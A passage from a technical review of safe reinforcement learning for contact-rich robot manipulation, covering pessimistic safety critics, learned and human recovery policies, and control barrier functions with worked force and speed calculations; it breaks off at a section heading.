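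Like CPO, the method keeps each new policy close to the old one. Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, at δ = 0.01 per update. This keeps the average shift in the probability of any group of actions below about 7 percentage points. If an update is too large, the algorithm shrinks it, and after 20 failed attempts it keeps the old policy. Within the cap, a Lagrangian multiplier balances reward against the pessimistic cost.

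### What the simulations found

The experiments covered five simulated tasks. A point and a car each had to cross a maze without spending too long in traps. A robot arm had to push an upright block without toppling it and, in another task, push a block without leaving a marked area. A four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The pushing tasks come closest to contact-rich work, but neither counted excessive force as a failure.

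Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared their method with CPO, ordinary reinforcement learning with and without a 10-point penalty for each failure, and a critic built from 20 networks. Their method's failure rate during training was up to 50 per cent lower than that of earlier safe-exploration methods, and it earned similar or higher reward. CPO and the 20-network critic also came close to zero failures eventually, so the advantage of their method is mainly that it got there sooner. Each result averages only four runs.

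Failures still occurred with the tolerated failure rate χ set to zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues state that avoiding all failures is impossible when the robot's only information about danger is a signal that it has just failed. Before the first failure every c is 0, so the data do not distinguish a gentle approach from a violent one. The loss can raise the estimated danger of new actions without identifying which of them are harmful.

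Giving the critic labeled examples before training can reduce these early failures. In the car maze, Bharadhwaj and colleagues gave it 1,000 recorded steps marked safe or unsafe, and the failure rate dropped markedly. For a contact task, such examples could come from simulation or from staged collisions with scrap parts.

### A bound of 14 on a probability

The paper also proves that, with high probability, every updated policy satisfies

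P(failure) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate and Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates danger. The maximum cost advantage ε_C is the largest difference in danger, across all states, between the new policy's choice and the old policy's. The last term accounts for how a small change in behaviour leads the robot into different states, where further differences add up. With γ = 0.99 the robot looks about 100 steps ahead, and the square turns this into a factor of 10,000.

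Suppose the new policy is never more than 1 percentage point more or less dangerous in any state, so that ε_C = 0.01. With δ = 0.01, the last term is

0.141 × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 ≈ 14.

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information unless the Δ term cancels almost all of this. Shrinking the policy updates is impractical, because δ would have to be about two million times smaller to bring the last term down to 0.01.

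This example uses the values of γ and δ from Bharadhwaj and colleagues. They did not measure ε_C, which depends on a policy that does not exist until after the update, and their proof uses the worst case of 2. The last term is then about 2,800, and cancelling it requires an average overestimate of 28. The critic cannot overestimate by that much because they cap its output at 1.

With the more favourable value of 0.01, an overestimate of 14 percentage points would be enough. But even when the last round had no failures, an action passes the test only if its estimated danger is at most 0.0003, so a critic that overestimates danger by 14 points would reject nearly every action. According to the paper's appendix, a strong overestimate would halt the robot, which is why the search stops after 100 draws, and the guarantee fails early in training. Another theorem, that total failures grow only with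 the square root of the amount of data, depends on the same cancellation. The bound shows which quantities matter, but the evidence for the method comes from its simulations.

Later work has not closed this gap. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which includes tests on humanoid and aerial robots, describes its guarantees as loose compared with the safety achieved in practice. Its experiments break some of the theory's assumptions about step size and the number of trials, and nobody has tightly bounded the bias of the learned critics.

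### Disagreement and spread

To get a pessimistic estimate from an ensemble, the designer trains several critics from different random starting points and treats differences between their estimates as a sign of missing data. *Don't Trade Off Safety* uses the mean estimate plus k standard deviations. If five critics estimate the danger of an approach at 2, 2, 3, 4 and 14 per cent, the mean is 5 per cent, and with k = 2 the pessimistic estimate is about 14 per cent. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) instead averages only the most pessimistic estimates, and tests this on a simulated four-legged robot. Neither rule helps if all the critics make the same mistake, which is quite possible when they share their data and design.

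A distributional critic predicts the distribution of an action's possible costs, while an ordinary critic predicts only the average. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) was an early example of calculating tail risk directly from such a prediction. A common version assumes that costs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average cost of the worst tenth of outcomes is then μ + 1.75σ (*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, 2026).

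Contact forces may not follow a bell curve. The erratic policy from the earlier comparison exceeded the force limit once in a hundred trials, by 100 N, so its excess has a mean of 1 N and a standard deviation of about 10 N. A bell curve with those values predicts an average excess of 21.5 N in the worst 5 per cent of trials, close to the true 20 N, but only 27.5 N in the worst 1 per cent, where the true figure is 100 N. In the 2026 tests, a critic that assumed a bell curve met the tail limit in every run on only two of four simulated walking and running tasks.

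Li, Kooij and Spaan avoid the assumption in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) by predicting quantiles, the values below which given fractions of outcomes fall. They pool the quantiles from several critics and discard the lowest. For example, if the pooled costs are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7, dropping the two zeros raises the average from 2 to 3.3. In simulation, their method controlled the costs incurred during data collection well, but they warn that this control fails early in training, when the critics have too little data.

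The spread of a critic's predicted costs measures how much the outcome of an action varies, while disagreement between critics indicates uncertainty from a lack of data. If a push has ended badly one time in ten over a thousand trials, more data will not remove that variation. For a push the robot has never tried, a single distributional critic can still predict a narrow range of costs, so Li and colleagues use disagreement between critics as well.

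A critic can also become worse at recognizing danger as the policy improves, because failures become rare and it trains mostly on safe data. Ju and colleagues keep unsafe examples in a separate store and include a fixed share of them in every training batch. Gao and colleagues add an artificial cost to states that resemble earlier unsafe ones, and reduce it when the total estimate gets too high. Their method cut violations in simulation, but it can only flag dangers similar to those the robot has already encountered.

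### When caution stops the learning

Like an oversized penalty, an overestimate of danger can keep the robot from the practice it needs. If the critic wrongly rejects a light touch on the rim of the hole, the robot never collects the data needed to correct that estimate. Insertion is especially prone to this problem because pegs that jam and pegs that go in are in nearly the same place moments before. A critic that generalises broadly from the jams will also reject the movements needed to insert the peg.

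*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports that lowering the cost limit for CPO reduced failures but made the policy more timid. At a limit of 0.01, the simulated robot stayed still and learned nothing about the task. Bharadhwaj and colleagues saw a milder effect, in which stricter failure limits slowed progress on the task. Ju and colleagues found that critics with longer horizons catch more delayed failures but are harder to train and can become too conservative in unfamiliar conditions.

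*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm designed to become less cautious as the robot learns. It trains an ensemble of models to predict the next state and adds a multiple of their disagreement to the cost at every step. The resulting pessimistic estimate may at first rule out the best policy, so SOOPER rewards the robot for visiting permitted states where the models disagree. The new data reduce the disagreement, which lowers the added cost and makes more actions acceptable.

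### Tests on real robots

Wendl and colleagues used SOOPER to train a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, making 60 decisions a second. The car started with a cautious policy from a simulator and switched back to it whenever the cost so far plus a pessimistic estimate of future cost was about to exceed the limit. In five training runs, the car stayed within its cost limit throughout and ended with roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy.

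The accompanying safety proof assumes that the starting policy is safe, that the models' stated uncertainty is accurate, and that the next state changes smoothly with the current one. The smoothness assumption is harder to meet in contact tasks. On the surface from the earlier example, a 1 mm change in height raises the force from zero to 20 N. The experiment did not test this case because the car only had to avoid obstacles.

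In Shithil and Liu's experiment, a real arm learned to pick up a USB connector and plug it into a motherboard without entering forbidden areas or pressing too hard. Their system trains two critics and uses the higher of their risk estimates. Each critic also outputs a measure of how much evidence supports its estimate. If either the risk or the uncertainty is too high, a recovery policy takes over. Every method trained in three separate three-hour sessions, and the final policies made 50 attempts each.

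| Method | Successful insertions | Unsafe events per session |
|---|---|---|
| SERL, no safety critic | 71% | 56 |
| Cost penalty only | 70% | 37 |
| Ordinary safety critic with recovery policy | 68% | 35 |
| SEVI, reacting to risk only | 66% | 32 |
| SEVI, reacting to risk and uncertainty | 83% | 15 |

All the versions with recovery used the same recovery policy, so the difference between 32 and 15 events comes from the uncertainty test. The risk estimate alone did little better than an ordinary critic. Its threshold was also lenient, allowing actions with an estimated risk of up to 0.65. Most of the benefit of pessimism came from refusing actions for which the critic had too little evidence. Refusing them did not slow learning here, and the most cautious version also inserted the most connectors.

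Shithil and Liu prefer their critic to an ensemble partly because it is faster, taking 2.6 ms per decision on the real task against the ensemble's 8.2 ms. Both are fast enough for decisions 100 ms apart, so accuracy is a better reason to prefer the critic. Under familiar conditions, each flagged 82 per cent of the unsafe trials. With distracting objects added and the cables rearranged, the critic flagged 57 per cent and the ensemble 43 per cent. The critic still missed more than four in ten unsafe trials after this fairly modest change to the workbench, and Shithil and Liu claim no formal guarantee.

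The count of 15 events also excludes the failures used to train and calibrate the critic. It learned from demonstrations of failure, and Shithil and Liu set its thresholds with 50 successful and 50 failed trials before the counted sessions began. A person can stage such failures more gently than a learning robot would, and the same set can be reused for several training runs. But if a part is expensive to break, the total should include these failures.

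## How does a learned recovery policy take over from the task policy?

When a safety critic rejects an action, the robot needs another action to take. In Shithil and Liu's USB experiment, a recovery policy supplied it. Recovery policies grew out of attempts to spare people from resetting the scene after every trial.

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains a forward policy to attempt the task and a reset policy to return the scene to its starting state, and alternates between them. The reset policy's value function also serves as a safety test. If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, Q_reset(s, a) is, ignoring discounting, the probability that the robot can still get back after taking action a. When this value falls below a minimum, the algorithm cancels the action and switches to the reset policy. If the reset policy fails several times in a row, a person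 has to restore the scene (a "hard reset").

In simulation, a robot learned to push a puck to a goal with half as many hard resets as ordinary training needed, and a robot running near a cliff needed about a tenth as many as ordinary training. For peg insertion, Eysenbach and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the forward policy pulled the peg out and the reset policy put it back. As insertion improved, the reset policy took over farther from the hole, so the insertion task became harder at a suitable pace. A policy that practised only insertion never solved the task.

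A full reset is often more than safety requires. For example, a gripper that has nearly toppled a block only has to back away from it. The method also assumes that the robot can undo the task from at least one successful end state, which rules out tasks such as closing a clip that can't be reopened. It treats all hard resets as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a wine glass.

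### The Recovery RL algorithm

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) replaced the full reset with a retreat to a nearby low-risk state. The task policy optimizes only the task reward, while the recovery policy only reduces the safety critic's risk estimate.

1. A person or a simple program first records examples of violations. For a task in which a gripper lifts one block out of a group, a program steered the gripper towards the block and added random noise close to it, so that blocks often toppled. This produced 20,000 recorded steps, 363 of them in violation.
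2. The algorithm trains the safety critic and the recovery policy on these recordings before the task policy moves the robot.
3. At each step of a trial, the task policy proposes an action, and the critic estimates its discounted probability of ending in a violation.
4. If the estimate is at or below a threshold ε, the robot carries out the proposal. Otherwise it carries out an action from the recovery policy. The task policy regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes the test.
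5. After every step, the algorithm updates the critic and the task policy with the new data. It also updates the recovery policy, at every step or after every trial depending on the version.

Performance on the block task dropped sharply without pretraining, while switching off the later updates to the critic and recovery policy did much less harm. Pretraining on 1,000 recorded steps worked nearly as well as pretraining on 20,000.

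### Which action should the task policy learn from?

Suppose the tool hovers just above the board and the task policy proposes moving 10 mm down. The critic rejects this, and the recovery policy lifts the tool by 10 mm instead. The training record could list either movement as the action.

If it lists the lift, the task policy's value function learns what lifting does and receives no result for the downward move. That move keeps whatever value it happened to have, possibly a high one, and the policy can go on proposing it indefinitely. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore relabel the record with the proposed action. It then shows that a proposal to move down left the tool 10 mm higher and earned nothing, so the value of the proposal falls. In effect, the task policy trains in a world with altered physics, in which dangerous actions turn into recovery actions:

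P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if the critic accepts a, and P(s′ | s, a_rec) if it does not.

The critic and the recovery policy must learn from the action the robot carried out. If their records were relabelled with the proposed action, the critic would learn that proposals to move down never cause violations, and would start to rate them as safe. Recovery RL therefore stores each step twice, once with the proposed action and the reward, and once with the executed action and the violation signal. When Thananjeyan and colleagues left out the relabelling on the block task, the robot rarely completed the task.

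The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead advises that the critic behind a shield learn from the executed action, and Shithil and Liu also store executed actions for their task policy. Their robot still needed fewer interventions as training went on, so relabelling is not essential. However, they report that early in training the task policy could keep proposing rejected actions, with control switching back and forth, the problem relabelling is meant to solve.

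Under relabelling, the task policy learns the value of its proposals only with recovery switched on, so its values for dangerous actions are wrong if somebody later removes the recovery policy. Even with recovery on, a dangerous proposal may reduce the task policy's return only slightly. If recovery delays a successful insertion by ten steps and γ is 0.99, the proposal is still worth about 90 per cent of a clean insertion.

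The altered dynamics also change whenever the critic or the recovery policy changes, which makes earlier data outdated. Thananjeyan and colleagues can treat the task policy's problem as an ordinary Markov decision process only because they assume that the critic and recovery policy stay fixed after pretraining.

The choice of learning algorithm also matters. Soft actor-critic, which Recovery RL uses, can learn from actions chosen by another policy, whereas on-policy algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) assume that the current policy produced all the data. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) argue that relabelled recovery steps bias on-policy algorithms. They compute the task policy's update only from the steps it controlled, but still count rewards from the whole trial. A separate term trains the policy to copy recovery actions from successful recoveries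 only. In three simulated walking and running tasks, this method led to 21 to 255 times fewer falls during training than standard PPO. The comparison assumes that a working recovery controller is already available.

### How early recovery starts

The threshold ε looks like a limit on the probability of a violation, but discounting turns it partly into a setting for time. Suppose a violation is certain to happen n steps from now. All costs before it are 0, so the action's danger value is γ_riskⁿ, where γ_risk is the critic's discount factor. Recovery starts when this value exceeds the threshold:

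γ_riskⁿ > ε, or n < ln ε / ln γ_risk.

For one version of the block task, Thananjeyan and colleagues set γ_risk to 0.85 and ε to 0.35, for which the formula gives n < 6.5. Seven steps before a certain violation, the value is 0.32 and the task policy stays in control. One step later it rises to 0.38 and recovery starts. With these settings, recovery on the 2 kg tool from the earlier example, which moves 10 mm between decisions, would start 0.6 seconds, or 60 mm, before the violation.

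When the violation has probability p < 1, the value is p·γ_riskⁿ, so recovery starts later. With p = 0.5 and the same settings, it starts only two steps before the possible violation.

| Task | Discount γ_risk | Threshold ε | Warning before a certain violation | Probability needed three steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block task, recovery without a model | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 steps | 59% |
| Block task, recovery with a model | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps | 57% |
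| Obstacle avoidance on a surgical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps | 30% |
| USB insertion (Shithil and Liu) | 0.99 | 0.65 | 42 steps | 67% |

The surgical robot and the USB robot differ most. The surgical robot's critic reacts to modest risks close by, while the USB robot's critic reacts to near-certain failures 4.2 seconds ahead, more than a third of a full trial. If a violation has a 50% chance of happening, the USB robot's risk test never triggers, however close the violation is, and only the separate uncertainty test can trigger the recovery policy. Raising the discount gives more warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that when it was too high, the critic predicted danger across the whole map and could no longer separate safe states from unsafe ones.

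The warning also tends to get shorter during training. In many of the first recordings, the robot heads straight for a violation, so the formula applies directly. Later, the critic trains on the combined behaviour of both policies. If recovery reliably prevents a violation from 30 mm away, a violation is no longer certain at 60 mm, and the critic's estimate there falls. In the extreme case, recovery starts only at the last moment when it can still succeed, which leaves no margin for error in the estimate.

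Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, note that Recovery RL had no safety or convergence guarantees, and provide some for a related method. Their critic estimates the risk of taking the proposed action once and then following the backup policy. The task policy may act again at the next step, so these risks can add up over a trial. The method therefore divides a total risk budget among the steps. With a budget of 5 per cent and 100 steps, each action may carry a risk of at most 0.05 per cent. Violations are not discounted, so a late one counts as much as an early one. The guarantee requires a safe starting state and a correct risk estimate, and the main proofs cover problems with a finite number of states, a condition that camera images and contact forces do not meet.

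### What the experiments tested

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. In four, a point had to reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles, and one of these four used only camera images as input. The other two were versions of the block task, in which the gripper had to lift a red block without toppling any block. In the harder version, the gripper also had to avoid a second arm that swept through the workspace.

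The comparison included five earlier safe-learning methods. One subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation, and another uses the ordinary Lagrangian method. A third starts with a large multiplier and lets it decay, a fourth adds the critic's risk estimate to the reward as a penalty, and the last combines a Lagrangian with resampling any action the critic rejects. All but the fixed-penalty method used the same pretrained critic as Recovery RL, so the comparison mostly isolates how each method uses the critic's risk estimate.

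The score was the number of successes divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to both to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation. The ratio can hide large differences in behaviour. A robot with 999 successes and 99 violations scores 10, and so does one with 9 successes and no violations, so the separate counts are more informative. On the simpler block task, the best version of Recovery RL had the most successes and the fewest violations, but on the version with the moving arm, it completed fewer tasks than the next best method.

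The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a cable-driven surgical robot. Its instrument had to come within 2 mm of a target, guided by an overhead camera, without touching red 3D-printed obstacles. Over three seeds, Recovery RL's ratio was three times that of the next best method, but it was compared only with the Lagrangian method and unconstrained learning. In obstacle avoidance, every touch is a failure and backing away is nearly always right, so the test does not show that the method suits contact-rich tasks on real robots, although Thananjeyan and colleagues take the result to suggest that it does. None of the counts include the violations recorded for pretraining, which made up 649 of 6,000 recorded steps for the surgical robot.

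### Failures after recovery has begun

On the block task, Recovery RL did well only when the recovery policy used a learned model of how the scene moves. The version without a model trains a network to output the action that the critic rates least dangerous in each state. If the critic wrongly rates some odd movement as safe, the network learns to choose it. The version with a model simulates 400 sequences of actions up to 15 steps ahead, keeps the 40 with the lowest total danger, and refines them over five rounds. A single wrong estimate has less influence on the total over 15 steps. Thananjeyan and colleagues similarly hypothesize that planning compensates better for the critic's errors. The version with a model also had six steps of warning instead of four, as the table shows, which may have contributed to its better performance.

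Even the better version often failed after recovery had started. The recovery policy was already in control for 98 per cent of its remaining violations on the simpler block task and 86 per cent in the ordinary maze. The share was much lower, at 27 per cent, on the block task with the moving arm. On the surgical robot, the critic had missed all the remaining violations.

A high percentage can have causes other than bad choices by the recovery policy. If the critic raises the alarm when the block is already tipping over, no action can save it, yet the violation counts as a failure of recovery. A high percentage could also indicate a good critic, because once the critic catches most dangers, the only violations left are those that no action could prevent. Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that the same alarm could call a human supervisor where a recovery policy is hard to learn.

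Recovery can also fail often enough to change what the task policy learns. In one of Daneshmand and colleagues' simulations, a four-legged robot fell in 8.7 per cent of its recoveries, over 40 times the rate for their two-legged runner. Standard PPO, both recovery methods they adapted for comparison and two CMDP methods failed to reach the target reward with the four-legged robot. Their method reached it with every seed, and copying only the successful recoveries made a large difference.

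### When backing away is dangerous

Moving away from the wall reduces the danger in a maze, but in a contact task the robot may be pressing on something that is holding it back, and retreating then releases the stored energy.

Take a jammed peg on an arm under impedance control, with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m. The recovery policy moves the target 20 mm upwards, but the peg stays put, so the virtual spring now pulls with 20 N and stores 0.2 J. If the peg suddenly comes free, a 2 kg tool without damping accelerates to

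v = e·√(k/m) = 0.02 × √(1,000/2) ≈ 0.45 m/s,

six times the approach speed that kept the force on the board below 15 N. With critical damping, just enough to prevent overshoot, the tool still reaches 0.16 m/s. A gentler recovery would first move the target back to the peg's actual position to unload the spring, ease off the sideways force, and only then pull.

If the robot has pressed a spring-loaded clip halfway down, lifting the tool quickly lets the clip fly up, so it may be safer to hold still or finish the push. In a handover, opening the gripper can drop the object on someone's foot, while backing away with the gripper closed pulls at the person's hand.

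A critic can learn such distinctions only if its data contain them. Its inputs must include the contact force or the recent motion, because a free peg and a jammed one can look identical in a camera image. Its data must also include retreats that went wrong. Recordings that end at the first violation show what led to it, but not what happens when the robot pulls on a jammed peg. A fixed backup controller that always brakes or lifts has the same weakness.

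The reflex policy in *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, which kept the palm force low in the box-lifting example, avoids the retreat. It runs continuously beneath the main controller, which specifies the motion and whether contact is permitted, so no critic is needed to time a switch. But the reflex policy only changes how the robot carries out a command, so something else must still stop an insertion into the wrong socket.

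### Learned recovery in a USB insertion

Shithil and Liu trained their recovery policy for the contact task itself. They steered the real arm by hand from 200 near-failures back to safer positions and trained the policy only on recordings of these recoveries. Letting it experiment would have been risky, because a recovery policy operates close to the states in which things break. The training rewards low estimated danger and keeps the policy close to what the operator did. The policy can therefore learn techniques such as wiggling a stuck connector before pulling, without anyone writing them down as rules.

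Two kinds of trouble were examined separately. Either the arm had hit something and had to break contact, or it was stuck, for instance in a narrow gap between two video ports, and had to work itself free. The results were nearly the same. In both cases, as in the main comparison, adding the uncertainty test to the risk test cut unsafe events by at least half and raised the success rate.

The gain was much smaller in a simulated task where the robot carried a nut and fitted it onto a peg. Jamming, dropping the nut and moving it out of reach all counted as violations. Full SEVI had 310 unsafe events per training run, compared with 358 for an ordinary critic with the same recovery policy. SEVI's critic flagged only 66 per cent of the unsafe trials under familiar conditions and 48 per cent when the nut and peg started in unusual positions.

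Shithil and Liu say that their recovery movements are not optimised to be short or efficient. Other designs give the recovery policy more control over the contact. SRL-VIC (2024), for example, combines recovery with adjustable arm stiffness.

### Human takeover

A person can also act as the recovery policy. HIL-SERL, the system described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, is the best-known example for contact tasks. An operator watches the robot train and can take over at any time with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves in all directions. The operator usually does so when the robot is heading for a state it cannot get out of or keeps repeating something useless.

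The system keeps demonstrations in one data store and the robot's own experience in another, and draws half of each training batch from each. Human corrections go into both stores, while the policy's own actions go only into the second, so the corrections carry extra weight. Operators step in often at first and less as the policy improves. In the paper's training curves, the share of time under human control eventually reached zero.

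The final policies succeeded in all 100 test trials on nearly every task, usually after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Without corrections, success fell to 48 per cent for inserting a memory card and to zero for the car dashboard task, even with 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30. These figures show that corrections help learning, but they provide little evidence about safety because the paper does not count violations. It does mention that training left the delicate computer parts undamaged and that the computer started up after the robot assembled it.

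People can recognise a snagged cable even when no critic has been trained on one, but they need roughly 200 ms to react. In that time the 2 kg tool travels 20 mm, and the force of its impact peaks 16 ms after contact. The operator therefore has to anticipate the impact, and some tasks are too fast even for that. HIL-SERL describes corrections as impractical for knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, and uses 30 demonstrations instead.

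Constant supervision also takes a lot of human time. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to replace it and lists three situations in which operators step in. The arm may hover around one spot with ever smaller movements, wrong value estimates may drive it away from the object, or it may be about to hit something or get stuck. Only the last is a safety problem, so a count of human interventions is a poor measure of danger. Reducing supervision is harder on more complicated hardware. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), which trains a hand with 16 independent joint movements, notes that every exploratory mistake uses up robot time, requires a reset and takes somebody's attention.

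An operator's rescue can also lead training to overvalue the action that made it necessary. If the policy jams a peg and the operator frees it and completes the insertion 50 steps later, discounting a reward of 1 at γ = 0.99 gives the action that caused the jam a value of about 0.6, although the policy might never have freed the peg on its own. *ReF-HIL* (2026) describes this effect, and *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) traces it to algorithms that treat every step of a rescued trial alike. The HIL-SERL paper advises operators against repeatedly giving long corrections that end in success, because they inflate the value estimates and make training unstable.

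One remedy is to treat the takeover as evidence that something has just gone wrong. *Res-HIL* (2026) uses the timing of interventions to adjust the reward. This depends on operators stepping in promptly and for consistent reasons, but *GAINS* (2026) argues that real interventions are often late, inconsistent or noisy. If the operator reacts two seconds after the peg jams, a robot making ten decisions a second has taken 20 more actions, and penalizing only the last few would miss the one that caused the jam.

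## How does a barrier function correct an action, and does its guarantee survive contact?

A recovery policy or a human operator replaces the task policy's entire action, whereas a control barrier function usually changes only part of it. The barrier function also comes with a mathematical proof that the robot will stay within its limit. The proof depends on assumptions that suit a car keeping its distance from the car ahead, but nearly all of them are harder to satisfy when a robot makes contact.

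### How the correction works

A control barrier function h assigns each robot state a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the 2 kg tool and the 15 N limit, a simple choice is h = 15 − F, where F is the measured force in newtons. The goal is forward invariance, meaning that a robot that starts inside the safe set never leaves it.

A shield could achieve this by never letting h fall, but then the tool could never press harder than it already does. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, call this condition, which earlier work had used, too restrictive. They let h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. The simplest version of their condition is

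ḣ ≥ −α·h,

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a rate constant. If the condition always holds, h(t) is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), which shrinks towards zero but never gets there. With α = 10 per second, the tool may use up at most 63 per cent of its remaining margin in 0.1 seconds.

To apply the condition to a command u, the designer needs a model of how the state changes, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)·u. Here f describes what happens without a command, and g describes what the command adds. In every control cycle, the shield then solves

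minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ∇h·(f + g·u) ≥ −α·h,

where ∇h lists how h changes with each part of the state. This is a quadratic program, a problem with a squared objective and linear constraints, and small ones are quick to solve. The answer is the permitted command closest to the policy's proposal. If the proposal already meets the condition, it passes unchanged. Suppose the policy wants to slide the tool sideways at 20 mm/s while pushing down at 30 mm/s, and the condition permits only 5 mm/s downwards. Without friction, the shield leaves the sideways motion alone and cuts the downward speed to 5 mm/s.

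### The 2 kg tool again

Assume that the robot accepts velocity commands and follows them exactly. On a surface with a stiffness k of 20,000 N/m, a downward speed v raises the force at the rate k·v, so ḣ = −k·v. The condition becomes

v ≤ α·(15 − F)/k.

With α = 10 per second, the tool may move down at up to 5 mm/s when the force is 5 N and up to 2.5 mm/s when it is 10 N. At 15 N it has to stop, and at 16 N it has to back away at 0.5 mm/s or more. If the policy keeps moving the tool down as fast as the shield allows, the force reaches 9.5 N after 0.1 seconds and 14.3 N after 0.3 seconds, but never quite reaches 15 N.

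The formula permits 7.5 mm/s at 0 N. The force sensor reads zero whether the tool is 0.1 mm or 200 mm above the board, so a shield that always applies the formula limits the tool to 7.5 mm/s in free air too. A 200 mm descent then takes 27 seconds instead of 2.

A shield that acts only after touch lets the robot approach at the usual 0.1 m/s, which is 13 times the speed the shield permits at the moment of contact. The force then passes 15 N after 8.5 ms, as calculated earlier. To prevent this, the motors would have to pull back with about 6 N from the instant of touch, 16 N if they start 5 ms late, or 134 N if they start 8 ms late.

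The robot can approach quickly only if it knows where the surface is. On this board, 15 N corresponds to a depth of 0.75 mm, so the designer can put the barrier on position instead. With d as the height above the board, h = d + 0.75 mm, and the condition becomes

v ≤ 10·(d + 0.75 mm) per second.

The tool can now travel at 0.1 m/s until it is about 9 mm above the board, then slows to 7.5 mm/s at contact. The descent takes 2.2 seconds. But if the board is 1 mm higher than the robot's estimate, this barrier permits a depth of 1.75 mm and a force of 35 N. A careful designer would therefore also keep the force barrier and have the tool move at 7.5 mm/s wherever the surface might be. Crossing that range takes 0.27 seconds if the board's height is uncertain by 1 mm either way, and 2.7 seconds if it is uncertain by 10 mm. Mulkana and colleagues put the barrier on the tool's kinetic energy, which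 a robot can also limit before contact.

In *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions*, Dickson, Pacheco Garcia and colleagues (2025) converted a force limit into a position limit for a soft, air-driven arm moving in a plane. On the real arm, their controller kept the contact force below its limit, while a controller without feedback did not. They assume that the robot knows the shape, location and stiffness of the surface, that the surface gives way only straight inwards, and that there is no friction.

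### What the proof assumes

The guarantee holds only if all of the following are true:

1. The robot starts inside the safe set.
2. The barrier describes the real danger, and the sensors measure it correctly. A barrier on force, for example, does not limit pressure.
3. The model of the robot and its surroundings is correct.
4. The barrier and the model change smoothly with the state. The corrected command must do so too, or the equations of motion may have no well-defined solution.
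5. The command affects ḣ directly, as a velocity command does in the example.
6. Every state in the safe set has a command that meets the condition and that the motors can deliver.
7. If there are several barriers, a single command can satisfy all of them.
8. The shield corrects the command continuously, and the robot carries it out exactly and without delay.

Finding a function that meets the sixth assumption is often the hardest part of the design and is closely related to computing reachable sets. The survey by Zhang and colleagues recommends these filters especially for the transition from free space to contact, where the assumptions are hardest to satisfy.

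### A jump at the moment of touch

In free air, moving the tool down does not change the force, so the exact condition permits any speed. On contact, the permitted speed drops instantly to 7.5 mm/s. No command can slow a moving tool instantly, and the proof for smooth systems does not cover such a jump.

In control theory, a hybrid system combines smooth motion with sudden jumps. *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (Jirwankar, Ochoa and colleagues, 2026) extends barrier functions to such systems by requiring that the state after every impact also lie in the safe set. Its example is a pendulum that hits a wall. The controller chooses a force while the pendulum swings, and at the impact it chooses the coefficient of restitution, which determines how fast the pendulum bounces back. An ordinary robot arm cannot choose the coefficient of restitution when it touches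 a circuit board, so it has to choose its speed before the impact, which again requires knowing roughly when the impact will come.

### Unknown stiffness and slow sampling

In theory, a wrong stiffness estimate does little harm if the robot is velocity-controlled. Suppose the shield assumes 20,000 N/m but the surface has a stiffness of 80,000 N/m. The force then approaches the 15 N limit four times as fast as intended, but it never crosses the limit because the permitted speed still falls to zero there.

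*Barrier functions enable safety-conscious force-feedback control* (Dawson, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to design a force limiter that works without an estimate of the stiffness. The limiter was tested on a two-armed robot with a limit of 25 N. The robot held its position with a 20 N bag hanging from its gripper and lowered the bag when another 5 N was added. A conventional stiffness controller, tuned to be as stiff as stability allowed, could not hold up even the 20 N bag.

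The test also violated the model behind the proof. A hanging bag does not behave like a spring, so lowering it did not immediately reduce the force. The load was applied without a fast collision, so the result provides little evidence about impacts. The barrier uses the square of the force, whose slope is zero at zero force, so it does not limit speed before contact.

The rate constant affects safety unless the shield can correct the command continuously. Dawson and colleagues write that it has no effect, but their shield ran at 30 Hz. With the barrier from the tool example, a 30 Hz shield would hold each command for 33 ms. At 7.5 mm/s, this would add 5 N on the 20,000 N/m surface, which is harmless, but 20 N on the 80,000 N/m surface, which exceeds the limit within one cycle.

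At 10 Hz, even the softer surface leaves no margin, because moving at 7.5 mm/s for 100 ms produces exactly 15 N. If the force reading is also one cycle old, the shield still reads 0 N and permits another 0.75 mm, which raises the force to 30 N. Preventing any overshoot with this delay requires lowering α from 10 to 2.5 per second, which reduces the permitted speed at touch to 1.9 mm/s. A force barrier should therefore run in the fast controller beneath the policy, at close to 1,000 Hz, rather than at the policy's rate.

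### When the motors command force

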